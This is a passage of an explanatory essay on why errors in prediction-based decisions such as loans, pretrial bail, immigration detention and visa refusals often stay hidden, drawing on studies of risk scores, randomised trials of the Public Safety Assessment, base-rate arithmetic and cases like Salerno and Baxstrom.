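Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "selective labels", which it credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), for settings where the decision determines whether a label exists. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and bail decisions leave the same gap.

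In their lending model, the bank gains 1 − *c* when a borrower repays and loses *c* when a borrower defaults, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the bank's costs. The bank records zero when it refuses a loan. Ideally, it would also record a loss for turning away a good borrower, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that it can't, because it never learns whether the person would have repaid. So it records the same amount for every refusal, including the mistaken ones.

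The gap also affects the next model. A person's chance of appearing in its training data is proportional to their chance of approval under the old rule. If no one in some group could get a loan under that rule, perhaps because of racism, the data include no one from that group. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a new model can then fit the recorded outcomes as well as any model could and still wrongly exclude the same people. Collecting more loan data under the old rule wouldn't help, since none of the loans would go to the excluded group.

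Bail records can hide missing labels by recording detained defendants as having appeared in court. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. About 3.8 per cent of all defendants failed to appear. Among those denied bail, the figure was 0.01 per cent, and the exceptions were mostly extreme events such as escape or death. Almost everyone in jail is therefore correctly recorded as having appeared, but this doesn't show whether they would have come if released, since the jail controlled their attendance. A programmer who took these labels at face value would treat the defendants whom judges trusted least as the most reliable people in the data.

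The problem extends beyond formal refusals of bail. Defendants who had a bail amount set but paid none or only part of it appeared in court in 99.3 per cent of cases, but Steging and Zbiegień treat those outcomes as unknown because most of these people were in jail. A judge may have been willing to release them, but they lacked the money, so the data cannot show whether they would have appeared if released, just as with defendants whom a judge ordered detained.

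Other decisions only partly prevent the outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction used in a decision is part of an intervention that may change the predicted outcome. A judge can release a defendant with or without supervision, set money bail or order detention. If a defendant flagged as likely to miss court is supervised and appears, the flag may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the supervision may have worked.

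When a flag leads to help, the better the help works, the harder it is to tell from the outcome whether the prediction was right. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of such help in schools and universities. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils will fail to finish school. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that suggested the system had little or no effect on pupils' success. If so, a flagged pupil who graduated would probably have graduated anyway, making the flag a false positive. At Georgia State University, a randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A student there who received advice and graduated might have done so because of the advice or might never have needed it, and nobody can tell which.

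Police patrols have the same ambiguity. If a model sends officers to a street and no crime occurs, the model may have picked the wrong street, or the officers may have deterred a crime. So errors can stay hidden even in patrol decisions, which Berman counts among the least harmful.

### When the outcome is too rare or too distant

Some outcomes remain possible after the decision but happen so rarely, or so much later, that they provide almost no test of a prediction. *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm* (Patel, 2017) cites a Cato Institute study finding that over forty years the United States issued 7.38 million visas for each one that went to a terrorist. At that rate, a tool that wrongly flagged one harmless applicant in a thousand would flag more than 7,000 of them for every terrorist. Even if officials admitted everybody, they would see so few attacks that they could hardly tell a good model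 from a poor one.

Von Hirsch had made a similar argument about violent crime, and added that no clear symptom precedes it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on statistical correlations, and even a well-designed model still produces false positives.

Errors are also harder to identify when a prediction has no time limit. A bail score predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing before the case closes, but a prediction that a visitor intends to commit terrorism has no such limit. Five years without an attack after admission are reassuring, but they don't prove that the suspicion was wrong.

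This kind of hidden error is at least a matter of degree. An agency that waits longer or pools more cases will learn something, without risking the release of anyone it would otherwise have locked up. But it needs to be patient and to record outcomes, and often nobody records them. Von Hirsch reported that Maryland could hold "defective delinquents" indefinitely on a prediction of danger, yet did not systematically check whether its predictions came true.

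### When the standard has no outcome at all

An agency can also try to predict something that no event could confirm or refute. In 2017, US immigration officials proposed automated vetting of visa applicants that would include predicting whether a person would become a "positively contributing member of society". Patel notes that this is obviously subjective. One official might count a nurse who sends most of her wages abroad, or a novelist who is rude about the government, as a contributor, while another might not. Admitting these applicants and following them for life wouldn't settle the disagreement. The prediction is unfalsifiable in something close to Popper's own sense, because the statement itself can't be tested, whatever the agency decides.

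The Maryland law had the same defect. It required an "actual danger to society" but did not define that danger. Von Hirsch warned that under such a standard one psychiatrist might confine only people likely to be violent, while another confined potential petty offenders as well. Von Hirsch therefore put precise legal standards ahead of validation, because the law has to define which conduct counts, and how likely it must be, before anybody can check whether a forecast was right.

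When a standard is vague or unprovable, agencies often predict something they can count instead. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions predicted whether a benefit claim contained an inaccuracy, deliberate or honest. Some errors are visible, because an official can check a flagged claim and find no inaccuracy. But if the tool flags a claimant who misread a form, the flag counts as correct, which hides the fact that the person did not commit fraud. The agency can then measure how accurately the tool predicts inaccuracies, but not how accurately it predicts fraud, which is what it wanted to know.

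### Reversible, reviewable and explainable errors

Falsifiability is easy to confuse with other good properties of a decision, and an agency may be tempted to offer one of these properties to make up for the lack of another.

An error is reversible if correcting it can undo the harm. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* reports that Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail because of a mistake by a facial recognition system. The mistake came to light, but she cannot get those months back. Hidden errors are not always grave, and some are reversible. Von Hirsch describes a test for screening army recruits that turns away some suitable people. Nobody learns that they would have made good soldiers, because they never serve. The error is as well hidden as a mistaken detention, but the army can accept the same person a year later, and von Hirsch thought that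 such rejections generally do little damage.

A decision is reviewable if someone with the power to change it can re-examine it. A defendant whom a US federal judge detains before trial can appeal, and the higher court can decide whether the evidence met the legal standard, but it can't find out whether the defendant would have come to court. Review is still valuable because it catches bad reasoning and wrong facts, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else. But if the judge reasoned well from accurate facts and the prediction was wrong anyway, the appeal will fail. When a border officer searches a suitcase and finds nothing, the mistake is obvious within minutes, yet the traveller has little to appeal against because the officer needed no reason to choose that bag.

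Explainability means that people can understand how a tool reached its result. Nobody can explain a drug dog's alerts in this way, but false alerts are still easy to expose. The Public Safety Assessment, a points-based bail score, is highly explainable. A defendant can use the published points to show that a clerk entered the wrong number of missed hearings, but nobody can use them to show that a correctly scored defendant, now in jail, would have returned to court. Publishing the formula is useful for other purposes, but it will not help a court system find these mistaken detentions.

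### Two hard cases

Suppose a targeting system flags an airline passenger as a possible future attacker, and officers search the passenger thoroughly and find nothing. Whether the flag was a false positive depends on what it predicted. The search shows that the flag was wrong if it meant the passenger was carrying a weapon that day, but is nearly irrelevant if it meant the passenger would attack somebody one day, since a future attacker has no reason to carry a weapon on an ordinary trip. The search may even have affected what officers found, if the passenger expected it and left a weapon at home.

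Events can confirm an open-ended forecast of this kind but never refute it, because the attack may always come next year. Popper made the same point about claims that something exists somewhere. Finding the thing proves the claim, but failing to find it never refutes it. A passenger may therefore stay flagged after twenty clean searches, and even many clean searches are poor evidence for or against the tool. A suitcase search can show that a prediction was wrong only if the agency was predicting what was in the suitcase. If the forecast had a deadline, such as an attack within two years, events could contradict it, although the outcome would still be very rare.

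Errors can be harder to identify in tax audits than in luggage searches, because the result may be contested. A search shows whether a suitcase contains cocaine, but an auditor who examines a flagged return may conclude that the taxpayer owes another £5,000 while the taxpayer maintains that the disputed deduction was lawful. Nobody can then say whether the flag was right until a tribunal decides, which may take years. If the taxpayer gives in because a lawyer would cost more than the bill, the question is never settled. In some audits the auditor agrees that the return was correct, and those false positives are as visible as a suitcase with no drugs in it.

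The figure that stands after any appeal is a better test of the agency's model than the auditor's first figure. The auditor knew about the flag and may have looked harder because of it, so the flag may have influenced the first figure. The later figure still misses errors in cases where people paid rather than dispute the amount.

These cases add two conditions to the definition of a falsifiable error. The prediction must name an outcome and the period in which it will happen, and somebody must establish whether it happened without relying on the flag. Bail scores meet the first condition but only partly meet the second, even for defendants whom judges release. A court clerk can record a missed hearing without knowing the score. But a new arrest depends partly on whom the police choose to watch, and they may arrest the wrong person. So when a released defendant is arrested again, the court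 will usually count its prediction of safety as a visible mistake, though the defendant may have done nothing.

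## Bail: testing predictions about people who were detained

A U.S. federal judge who jails a defendant before trial as dangerous is acting on a prediction. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the government must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people and the community. It must do so at a hearing where the defendant has a lawyer, may testify and may cross-examine witnesses. The judge must weigh factors listed in the Act, such as the charge and the defendant's background, and give written reasons for detention. The defendant can appeal the detention order immediately. Prosecutors can seek detention on this ground only in serious cases, such as violent crimes and major drug offences.

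Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro one of its captains, relying on wiretapped conversations and on two witnesses who would testify that Salerno had taken part in murder conspiracies. The trial court detained both men, who argued that jailing people for crimes they might commit is punishment without trial. Six justices held that detention under the Act protects the public and is not punishment, and that Congress had kept it a "carefully limited exception" to the norm of liberty. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that the Act let the government jail legally innocent people for predicted crimes unrelated to the charges against them.

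The majority had to find only that the Act could operate lawfully for some defendants, so it did not examine how often predictions of danger come true or say how likely a crime must be to justify detention. It repeated the Court's earlier view that "there is nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct". *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" at about 75 per cent on average. That figure has no legal force, but it is a useful yardstick for the numbers below. It measures confidence that no release conditions would be enough, which is slightly different from a 75 per cent chance of a crime.

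State courts handle most bail cases and have their own rules. Many of their judges also receive a score.

### What the Public Safety Assessment counts

The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists the nine facts used to calculate the PSA, the points-based bail score. Three are the defendant's age at arrest, whether the alleged offence is violent and whether another charge was already pending. The other six are earlier misdemeanour convictions, felony convictions, violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings and any previous sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs. A local formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), turns the PSA's two six-point scores and violence flag into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

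According to APPR, the PSA's designers could use only about half of the cases they gathered, because in the rest the data were incomplete or the person had been in jail.

For defendants whom judges release, the score predicts moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and report AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUC is the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a released defendant who missed court than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The pretrial tools rank about two in three such pairs correctly. Researchers can't check predictions this way for people in jail, so they have tried several indirect methods.

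### Comparing strict and lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* is a 2017 working paper about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It is partly out of date because New York rewrote its bail law in 2019, but later work still builds on its method. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and the criminal record. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the paper's main New York results means missing a hearing.

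Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released then missed court. This finding requires no guess about what jailed defendants would have done, and it shows that judges were releasing people who were predictably likely to miss court. But the released defendants who missed court are false negatives, and the question here is about people whom judges jailed.

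To test predictions about people who were detained, the paper compares strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose, in an invented example, that two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 850 people, of whom 130 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 miss court. Researchers take the lenient judge's 850 and remove, on paper, the 150 whom the model rates riskiest. If 55 of those 150 missed court, then 75 of the remaining 700 did. This matches the number of people the strict judge detained, but 25 fewer people miss court. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the lenient judge released all 850.

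The judges did worse than the model in this comparison. Stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points relative to the most lenient fifth and cut missed hearings by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same cut by raising the rate only 6.3 points, or a cut of 32.9 per cent by raising it the full 13. Instead, the extra people they jailed came from across the risk range. The second most lenient fifth of judges, for example, could have drawn all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

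So at least some of the strict judges' detentions were probably mistakes, in the sense that other defendants were better candidates for jail. This conclusion assumes that the judges see similar cases and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at choosing which risky-looking people to release. The paper's tests of both assumptions show no serious problem. A more basic limit is that the method can't test predictions about defendants whom every judge would jail.

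The paper's most quoted figures need a stronger assumption. They come from the simulation already mentioned, which cut missed hearings by about a quarter or the number of people in jail by about two-fifths. The model re-sorted all defendants, which meant releasing some whom the judges had jailed. The researchers estimated what those people would have done from the records of released defendants with similar characteristics. If judges jailed people because of something the data don't show, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the simulated releases would go worse than predicted. The paper reports that the gains survived fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information, though their size is less certain than their direction.

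### Giving judges the score at random

A model that would outperform judges on paper may change little once judges are given it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested this. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge the score only if the number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a written promise to return that costs nothing. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people, of whom nearly 30 per cent missed court and about 6 per cent were arrested for a new violent crime.

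The trial lets researchers compare hidden errors even though they can't observe them. In another invented example, 1,000 defendants go before a judge without the score and 1,000 similar defendants go before a judge with it. *N* is the number in each group who would come to court if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

| | Released and came to court | Released and missed court | Not released | Wrongly held |
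|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 550 | 200 | 250 | *N* − 550 |
| With the score | 570 | 190 | 240 | *N* − 570 |

Subtracting one row from the other removes *N*, so the score led to 20 fewer wrongful detentions and 10 fewer missed hearings, whatever *N* is. The total number of wrongful detentions is still unknown. With the score, it could be anything from 0 to 230. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that, in general, a trial like this one identifies the difference between two systems' error rates but not the rates themselves.

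The proof assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, a defendant behaved differently because the judge told them they were predicted to flee. The assumption is plausible in Dane County but not guaranteed, because prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score. The researchers also treat cash bail as the harsh decision and a signature bond as release, although some people pay their bail and go home, while others sign and stay in jail on another agency's hold.

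In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in about 75 per cent after seeing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. In 195 of the 943 cases where the judge decided without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond. Records of how those people behaved revealed some of the score's false positives. In 89 cases the judge set bail where the PSA would have recommended release. The researchers couldn't observe how those people would have behaved if released, so they could calculate only a range for the difference in errors. The range was still narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge on missed hearings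 and on violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The comparison treats a needless bail order and a missed offence as equally bad, and a county that feared crime much more might rank the judge and the PSA differently.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final summary, covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judicial officers moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the officer had the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the officer didn't. But 28 per cent of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, and missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

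Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or bail may have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if asked for a small cash deposit. The rest would act the same either way, so a better prediction could improve outcomes very little.

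### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues 2026) uses data from a similar trial covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing and no argument from the defendant or any lawyer. The file contains the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, whatever criminal history the judge looks up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

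This gave the researchers access to everything the judge saw, which the New York study lacked. They could compare people with equivalent files, some of whom got cash bail and some of whom didn't, and use the second group's behaviour to estimate what the first group would have done without cash bail. The New York simulation used the same reasoning, but the assumption behind it is easier to believe here. The assumption could still fail if a judge recognised a name, or if the language model used to process the police accounts missed a detail that swayed the judge. The sample also leaves out people whose records from other states the software couldn't read. Utah's decisions are convenient to study because a judge makes them alone from a file, but this also means the defendant has none of the hearing rights on which the *Salerno* majority relied. A later hearing can change the result.

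Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended, the reverse of what the trial in Wisconsin found. Without the PSA, they imposed cash bail on about 80 per cent of the people for whom it would have recommended release. With it, the figure was about 72 per cent. Whether this improved decisions depends on how bad it is to set bail needlessly, so Imai and colleagues calculate results for many possible answers. If needless bail is treated as a serious harm, decisions made with the PSA tend to be better. Under other assumptions, the data don't show which decisions are better.

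Local practice thus mattered more than the score in both places. The same tool looked too severe compared with judges in one county and lenient compared with judges in another state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When a court orders everyone out

Sometimes a court releases a whole group whom officials had classed as dangerous, which tests the prediction much more directly. In the classic example, from psychiatric detention, New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom, a prisoner whom doctors declared insane, in a prison-run hospital after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the state had denied him protections it gave to other people facing commitment. New York then had to move 967 similar patients to ordinary hospitals, although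 psychiatrists had judged them too dangerous to be there.

The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and published the results in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). About 20 per cent assaulted somebody, in hospital or after leaving it, so the feared violence did not happen for roughly four patients in five. Only about 3 per cent behaved so dangerously that the state returned them to a secure hospital.

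This evidence is unusually good in one respect. Officials did not choose which patients to release, so the result includes people whom no cautious doctor would have let go. It is weaker in others, because most of the patients were middle-aged, had spent years in confinement, and moved to hospitals where staff and medication may have prevented some assaults. A young man who has just been arrested is a different case, so the 80 per cent can't serve as an error rate for bail. The releases do show that a group detained on expert predictions can contain a large majority of harmless people without anybody noticing for years.

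### Filling the gaps in the records

A programmer building a bail model can't wait for a court to empty the jails and has to do something about the missing outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień, whose Pennsylvania records list nearly everyone denied bail as having come to court, tried five options:

- accept the recorded outcomes, which assumes that the detained people would have come to court anyway
- label everyone detained as a person who would have missed court, which assumes that the judges were always right
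- drop the detained people, which assumes that they resemble everybody else
- drop them, but give extra weight to released people who look like those whom judges usually detain
- give each detained person an outcome based on the 52 most similar cases with a known one

They trained three kinds of model with each option and tested them on cases held back from training. On cases with a known outcome, the choice of option hardly affected performance. Every combination scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, so the predictions were weak. On the detained group, every combination scored below 3, but those scores mean little because they were calculated using the labels in doubt.

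The same defendant could receive quite different probabilities of missing court depending on how gaps in the data were filled, and this choice sometimes mattered more than the type of model. This is a small study of one state's records, and a stronger model might be less sensitive to the method. But the result is a problem for validation, because an agency could compare the five versions on every case with a known outcome, find them about equally accurate, and have no evidence for choosing between them, even though the choice helps decide which people look dangerous.

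### The arithmetic of rare violence

Missing court is fairly common, which helps a prediction tool. Serious violence, the outcome people most often cite in public to justify detention, is rare. Pollanen puts the rate of arrest for a violent felony during pretrial release at 2 to 5 per cent in most places.

How often a flag is right depends on this base rate and on the tool's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely it is to flag someone who would offend as someone who wouldn't. Suppose 200 of 10,000 defendants (2 per cent) would commit a violent crime if released. A tool flags 40 per cent of those 200 and 10 per cent of the other 9,800, a likelihood ratio of 4. It makes 80 correct flags and 980 wrong ones. About 7.5 per cent of the flagged people would have offended, so a court that jailed everyone flagged would detain about 13 people for each one who would have been violent.

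The odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds before are 2 to 98, so a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 8 to 98. Rearranging the rule gives the likelihood ratio a tool needs for a chosen share of its flags to be correct.

| Base rate | Correct flags at a ratio of 4 | Detained per future offender | Ratio needed for half of flags to be correct | Ratio needed for 75% |
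|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 17% | 6 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 13 | 49 | 147 |

Current tools reach ratios of about 2 to 6, according to Pollanen, who calculates 4.3 for COMPAS from data on defendants in Florida. Rescaling the scores can't close the gap, because it doesn't change how people are ranked. The calculation also makes detention look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that jail prevents every offence the flagged people would have committed.

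New York's results are similar, though the researchers there were more optimistic about prediction. Among released defendants in the model's riskiest 1 per cent, 4.8 per cent committed murder, rape or robbery. Jailing about 21 such people would have prevented one person from committing one of those crimes. A model can therefore rank defendants much better than judges do even when nearly all of those it ranks riskiest would not commit serious violence.

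Arrest records add another distortion because they count arrests, not crimes, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. In Pollanen's example, two groups offend equally often, but the police watch one more closely and so record more risk factors among its harmless members. The same tool's flags are then right 64 per cent of the time in the less-policed group and 11 per cent in the other. The example is deliberately simple, and real differences are probably smaller.

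The base rate of 2 or 3 per cent comes from released defendants. If judges jail the most dangerous people, as they presumably do, the rate among all defendants is higher and more flags would be correct. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection and accepts that a higher base rate would reduce the ratio needed for half the flags to be correct. But he cites research by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used chance differences between judges and found that releasing people on the borderline of detention raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points. Even if the base rate doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, the ratio needed would be about 16, still far above what current tools achieve.

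That is a convincing reply for borderline defendants, but it doesn't cover the people whom nearly every judge would jail. If 30 per cent of them would commit a violent crime, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be right 63 per cent of the time. Pollanen also answers that if detained people are so dangerous, judges have evidently found them without the tool. This is a good argument against needing the tool, but it overlooks the possibility that judge and tool catch different people, as the New York data suggest. The evidence against Salerno included wiretaps and witnesses to murder plots, which may well have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds, unlike the PSA's nine facts from a criminal record. The arithmetic weakens the case for broad screening flags most, and it does not show that dangerousness can never be proved.

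### What nobody can show about one person

Suppose a county somehow learns that the 1 in 13 figure is exactly right for its violence flag. It then knows that about 980 of the 1,060 people it has jailed would have harmed nobody, but it still can't identify any of them.

Imai and colleagues describe the difficulty by sorting defendants into four types. Some would stay out of trouble whether or not the judge sets bail, some would reoffend either way, some would reoffend only without bail, and some would reoffend only with it. A defendant's type depends on what would happen under each decision, but the judge makes only one. Researchers using the trials, the lenient judges and the mass releases all substitute other people's behaviour for the missing outcome. The resulting averages are accurate only if the substitutes are good enough, and they don't establish what a particular detainee would have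 done.

Releasing the person later doesn't do much to test the prediction either. Justice Marshall's dissent records that Cafaro, whom the trial court had found too dangerous to release under any conditions, was released on a $1 million bond in October 1986, with the government's consent, after he became an informant for it. If he then committed no crimes, the original prediction might still have been correct, because an informant has reasons to behave well that a mob captain lacks.

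A county can respond to the flag's overall error rate by raising the threshold or no longer using the flag. A detained defendant is in a weaker position. His lawyer can argue that the flag is wrong twelve times out of thirteen, which is a strong general point, but it applies equally to all 1,060 people, including the 80 who would have been violent.

### Whether judges do any better

People who defend risk scores reply that this is a complaint about detention rather than about scores. Judges jailed people based on predictions long before there was software for it. Their errors were just as invisible, and no one published an AUC for their predictions. The likelihood-ratio rule applies to human judgment as well as formulas. Defenders argue that if a court must choose between two sources of untestable predictions, it should prefer the one with the better record where testing is possible.

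The New York study is their best evidence. Besides ranking defendants poorly, the judges seem to have responded to things that did not help predict risk. The researchers trained a second model to predict what a judge would decide in each case, then used its predictions as the decisions. Those decisions were much better than the judges' own. If judges had been departing from their usual pattern because they had noticed something important in the courtroom, the model should have done worse. More likely, they were reacting to mood or to a defendant's appearance.

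In an earlier experiment, ordinary volunteers predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced that result, then found that algorithms did better in three other datasets. People fell further behind when the researchers stopped telling them right away whether each answer was correct. Bail judges don't get immediate feedback either, and they never learn whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. However, the volunteers weren't judges, and they read only short descriptions, while judges have more information.

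In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge did. The two findings are compatible because the New York study compared judges with a flexible model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County study compared them with a nine-factor score built from national data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the research comparing algorithms with judges mixed, and it seems likely to stay that way because the results depend on which tool and which judges are compared.

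The defenders are right that any detention based on a prediction brings hidden errors, whether a judge or a formula makes the prediction. One practical advantage of scores is that a fixed formula treats identical files identically. A county that estimates its error rate this year therefore learns something about next year's cases, as long as the defendants and the police don't change much. This is a reason to run a local trial before relying on a score, and it doesn't support using a score without one. Because judges' predictions are also weak, courts have a reason to detain fewer people on predictions of either kind, but that weakness doesn't justify jailing people on a flag that is wrong twelve times in thirteen.

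### A tool that stopped recommending release

All of these methods assume that a tool's recommendation follows from its prediction. In US immigration detention, the government separated the two. From 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers across the country used software called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to hold someone during a deportation case. It rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, and could recommend detention, recommend release, or leave the choice to a supervisor.

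Kate Evans and Robert Koulish trace the tool's history in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). ICE altered the tool several times, and in 2017 removed its ability to recommend release. The tool still rated people as low risk, but a low rating could no longer lead to the recommendation an outsider would expect. Officers could still release people, but without a recommendation from the tool.

Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the tool rated as low risk, according to figures from the lawsuit *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020). From then until September 2019, it released about 3 per cent. The change in software came with a harsher enforcement policy under a new administration, so the fall can't be attributed to the software alone.

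Testing the accuracy of the risk ratings would not have revealed the alteration, because the ratings could have been as accurate as before. Somebody had to compare the ratings with the recommendations to find it. The policy also reduced the evidence about the ratings, because when the office detained a low-risk person it would previously have released, nobody could see whether that person would have come to the hearing.

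## Entry: visa refusals, border screening and watchlists

An immigration office that detains someone can later release them and see whether they attend their hearing. A consulate that refuses a visa seldom gets a similar chance to observe the applicant, because the applicant stays in another country. Officials can also stop a traveller before a flight or at the border. The legal standard and what the traveller learns differ at each stage.

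### Who can stop a traveller, and under what standard

The table follows a foreign visitor to the United States.

| Point in the journey | Who decides | Standard | What a refused traveller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | A consular officer abroad | The applicant must satisfy the officer that they will go home | The section of the law, seldom the evidence |
| Online authorisation (ESTA), for visitors who need no visa | Customs and Border Protection | The visitor must be eligible and pose no security or law-enforcement risk | That the answer is no, and that they can apply for a visa |
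| Boarding the aircraft | The airline, on the government's instructions | Officials must reasonably suspect a terrorist threat | For foreigners, usually nothing |
| Border inspection | A border officer | The visitor must show clearly that they may enter | A legal ground, after questioning |

Except at boarding, the burden of proof falls on the traveller. At a federal detention hearing, the government has to prove danger, so a prosecutor who relies on a score must defend it as evidence. A consular officer can refuse a visitor visa simply because he or she remains unconvinced. The law presumes that the applicant intends to stay permanently, and the applicant has to overcome that presumption, often in an interview of a few minutes. An unexplained flag can leave the officer in doubt even if it would prove nothing in court.

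The consequences of a false positive also vary. A visitor who fails the ESTA check can still apply for a visa, so the error may mean only a delay and a fee. An applicant who is refused a visa can usually apply again, but has no other route to the same trip.

### What a refusal leaves to count

Refusing someone entry, like detaining a defendant, prevents officials from learning whether a prediction was right, because they can't see whether the person would have overstayed or carried out an attack. They can still measure a few related things.

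Overstays are the most useful outcome to measure. DHS compares arrival and departure records, and for the 2023 financial year it counted about 565,000 overstays among 39 million expected departures, a rate of 1.45 per cent. But the figure covers only people officials admitted. A low rate for one nationality could mean that its citizens rarely overstay, or that consulates refuse anyone they doubt even slightly.

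Comparing officers would help separate these explanations. In an invented example, two officers at the same consulate each interview 1,000 similar applicants. The first admits 900, of whom 27 (3 per cent) overstay. The second admits 500, of whom 5 (1 per cent) overstay. If the first officer would admit everyone the second admits, the second refuses about 400 people whom the first would admit. About 22 of them would have overstayed, and about 378 would have left on time. Researchers used the same method to compare strict and lenient bail judges. It has the same limit here, because it gives no information about the 100 people whom both officers refuse. A consulate could run the comparison by assigning interviews at random.

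Later grants give weaker evidence that the first refusal was a mistake. A person who gets a visa on the second attempt and goes home on time may have deserved one the first time, or may have found a steady job in between. People who reapply are also not a random sample of those refused, because many others give up.

Successful appeals show that an officer misread the evidence or the law, but the tribunal also makes a forecast and can't observe the visit either. Until 2013, people whom the UK refused permission to visit relatives could appeal to a tribunal. Parliament then abolished the right to appeal for most of them, and officials lost a regular outside count of overturned refusals.

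Governments also treat refusals as if they were outcomes. To join the US Visa Waiver Program, which lets a country's citizens travel with an ESTA instead of a visa, a country must have a visitor visa refusal rate below 3 per cent. The EU's 2018 regulation on ETIAS, its online authorisation for visitors who need no visa, lets authorities define risks partly from unusual refusal rates in particular groups. Overstay statistics, which are a sounder basis, also feed into these definitions. But when an agency counts refusals as a sign of risk, a mistaken refusal, which already goes undetected, also helps justify later ones.

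### Software at the visa desk

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. Nationality was one of the inputs, and the department kept a secret list of nationalities that received a higher risk rating. Red applications received more scrutiny, took longer and were refused more often. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with the help of the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued in court papers that it discriminated by nationality and that refusals raised a nationality's risk rating, which led to more refusals.

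The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated work and that an officer decided every case. But it stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before a hearing, and promised a redesign that would look at unconscious bias and the use of nationality. It did not accept the allegations, and the case ended without a ruling on them. The government's borders inspector had already warned in 2017 that the tool's colours could in practice determine decisions.

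Nobody has published a test of how much the colours influenced officers' decisions. The gap in refusal rates between red and green applications doesn't show this, because red applications may have been weaker. The Home Office could have measured the tool's influence, though not its accuracy, by hiding the colour from officers in a random sample of cases and comparing the results, much as the Dane County trial did with bail scores.

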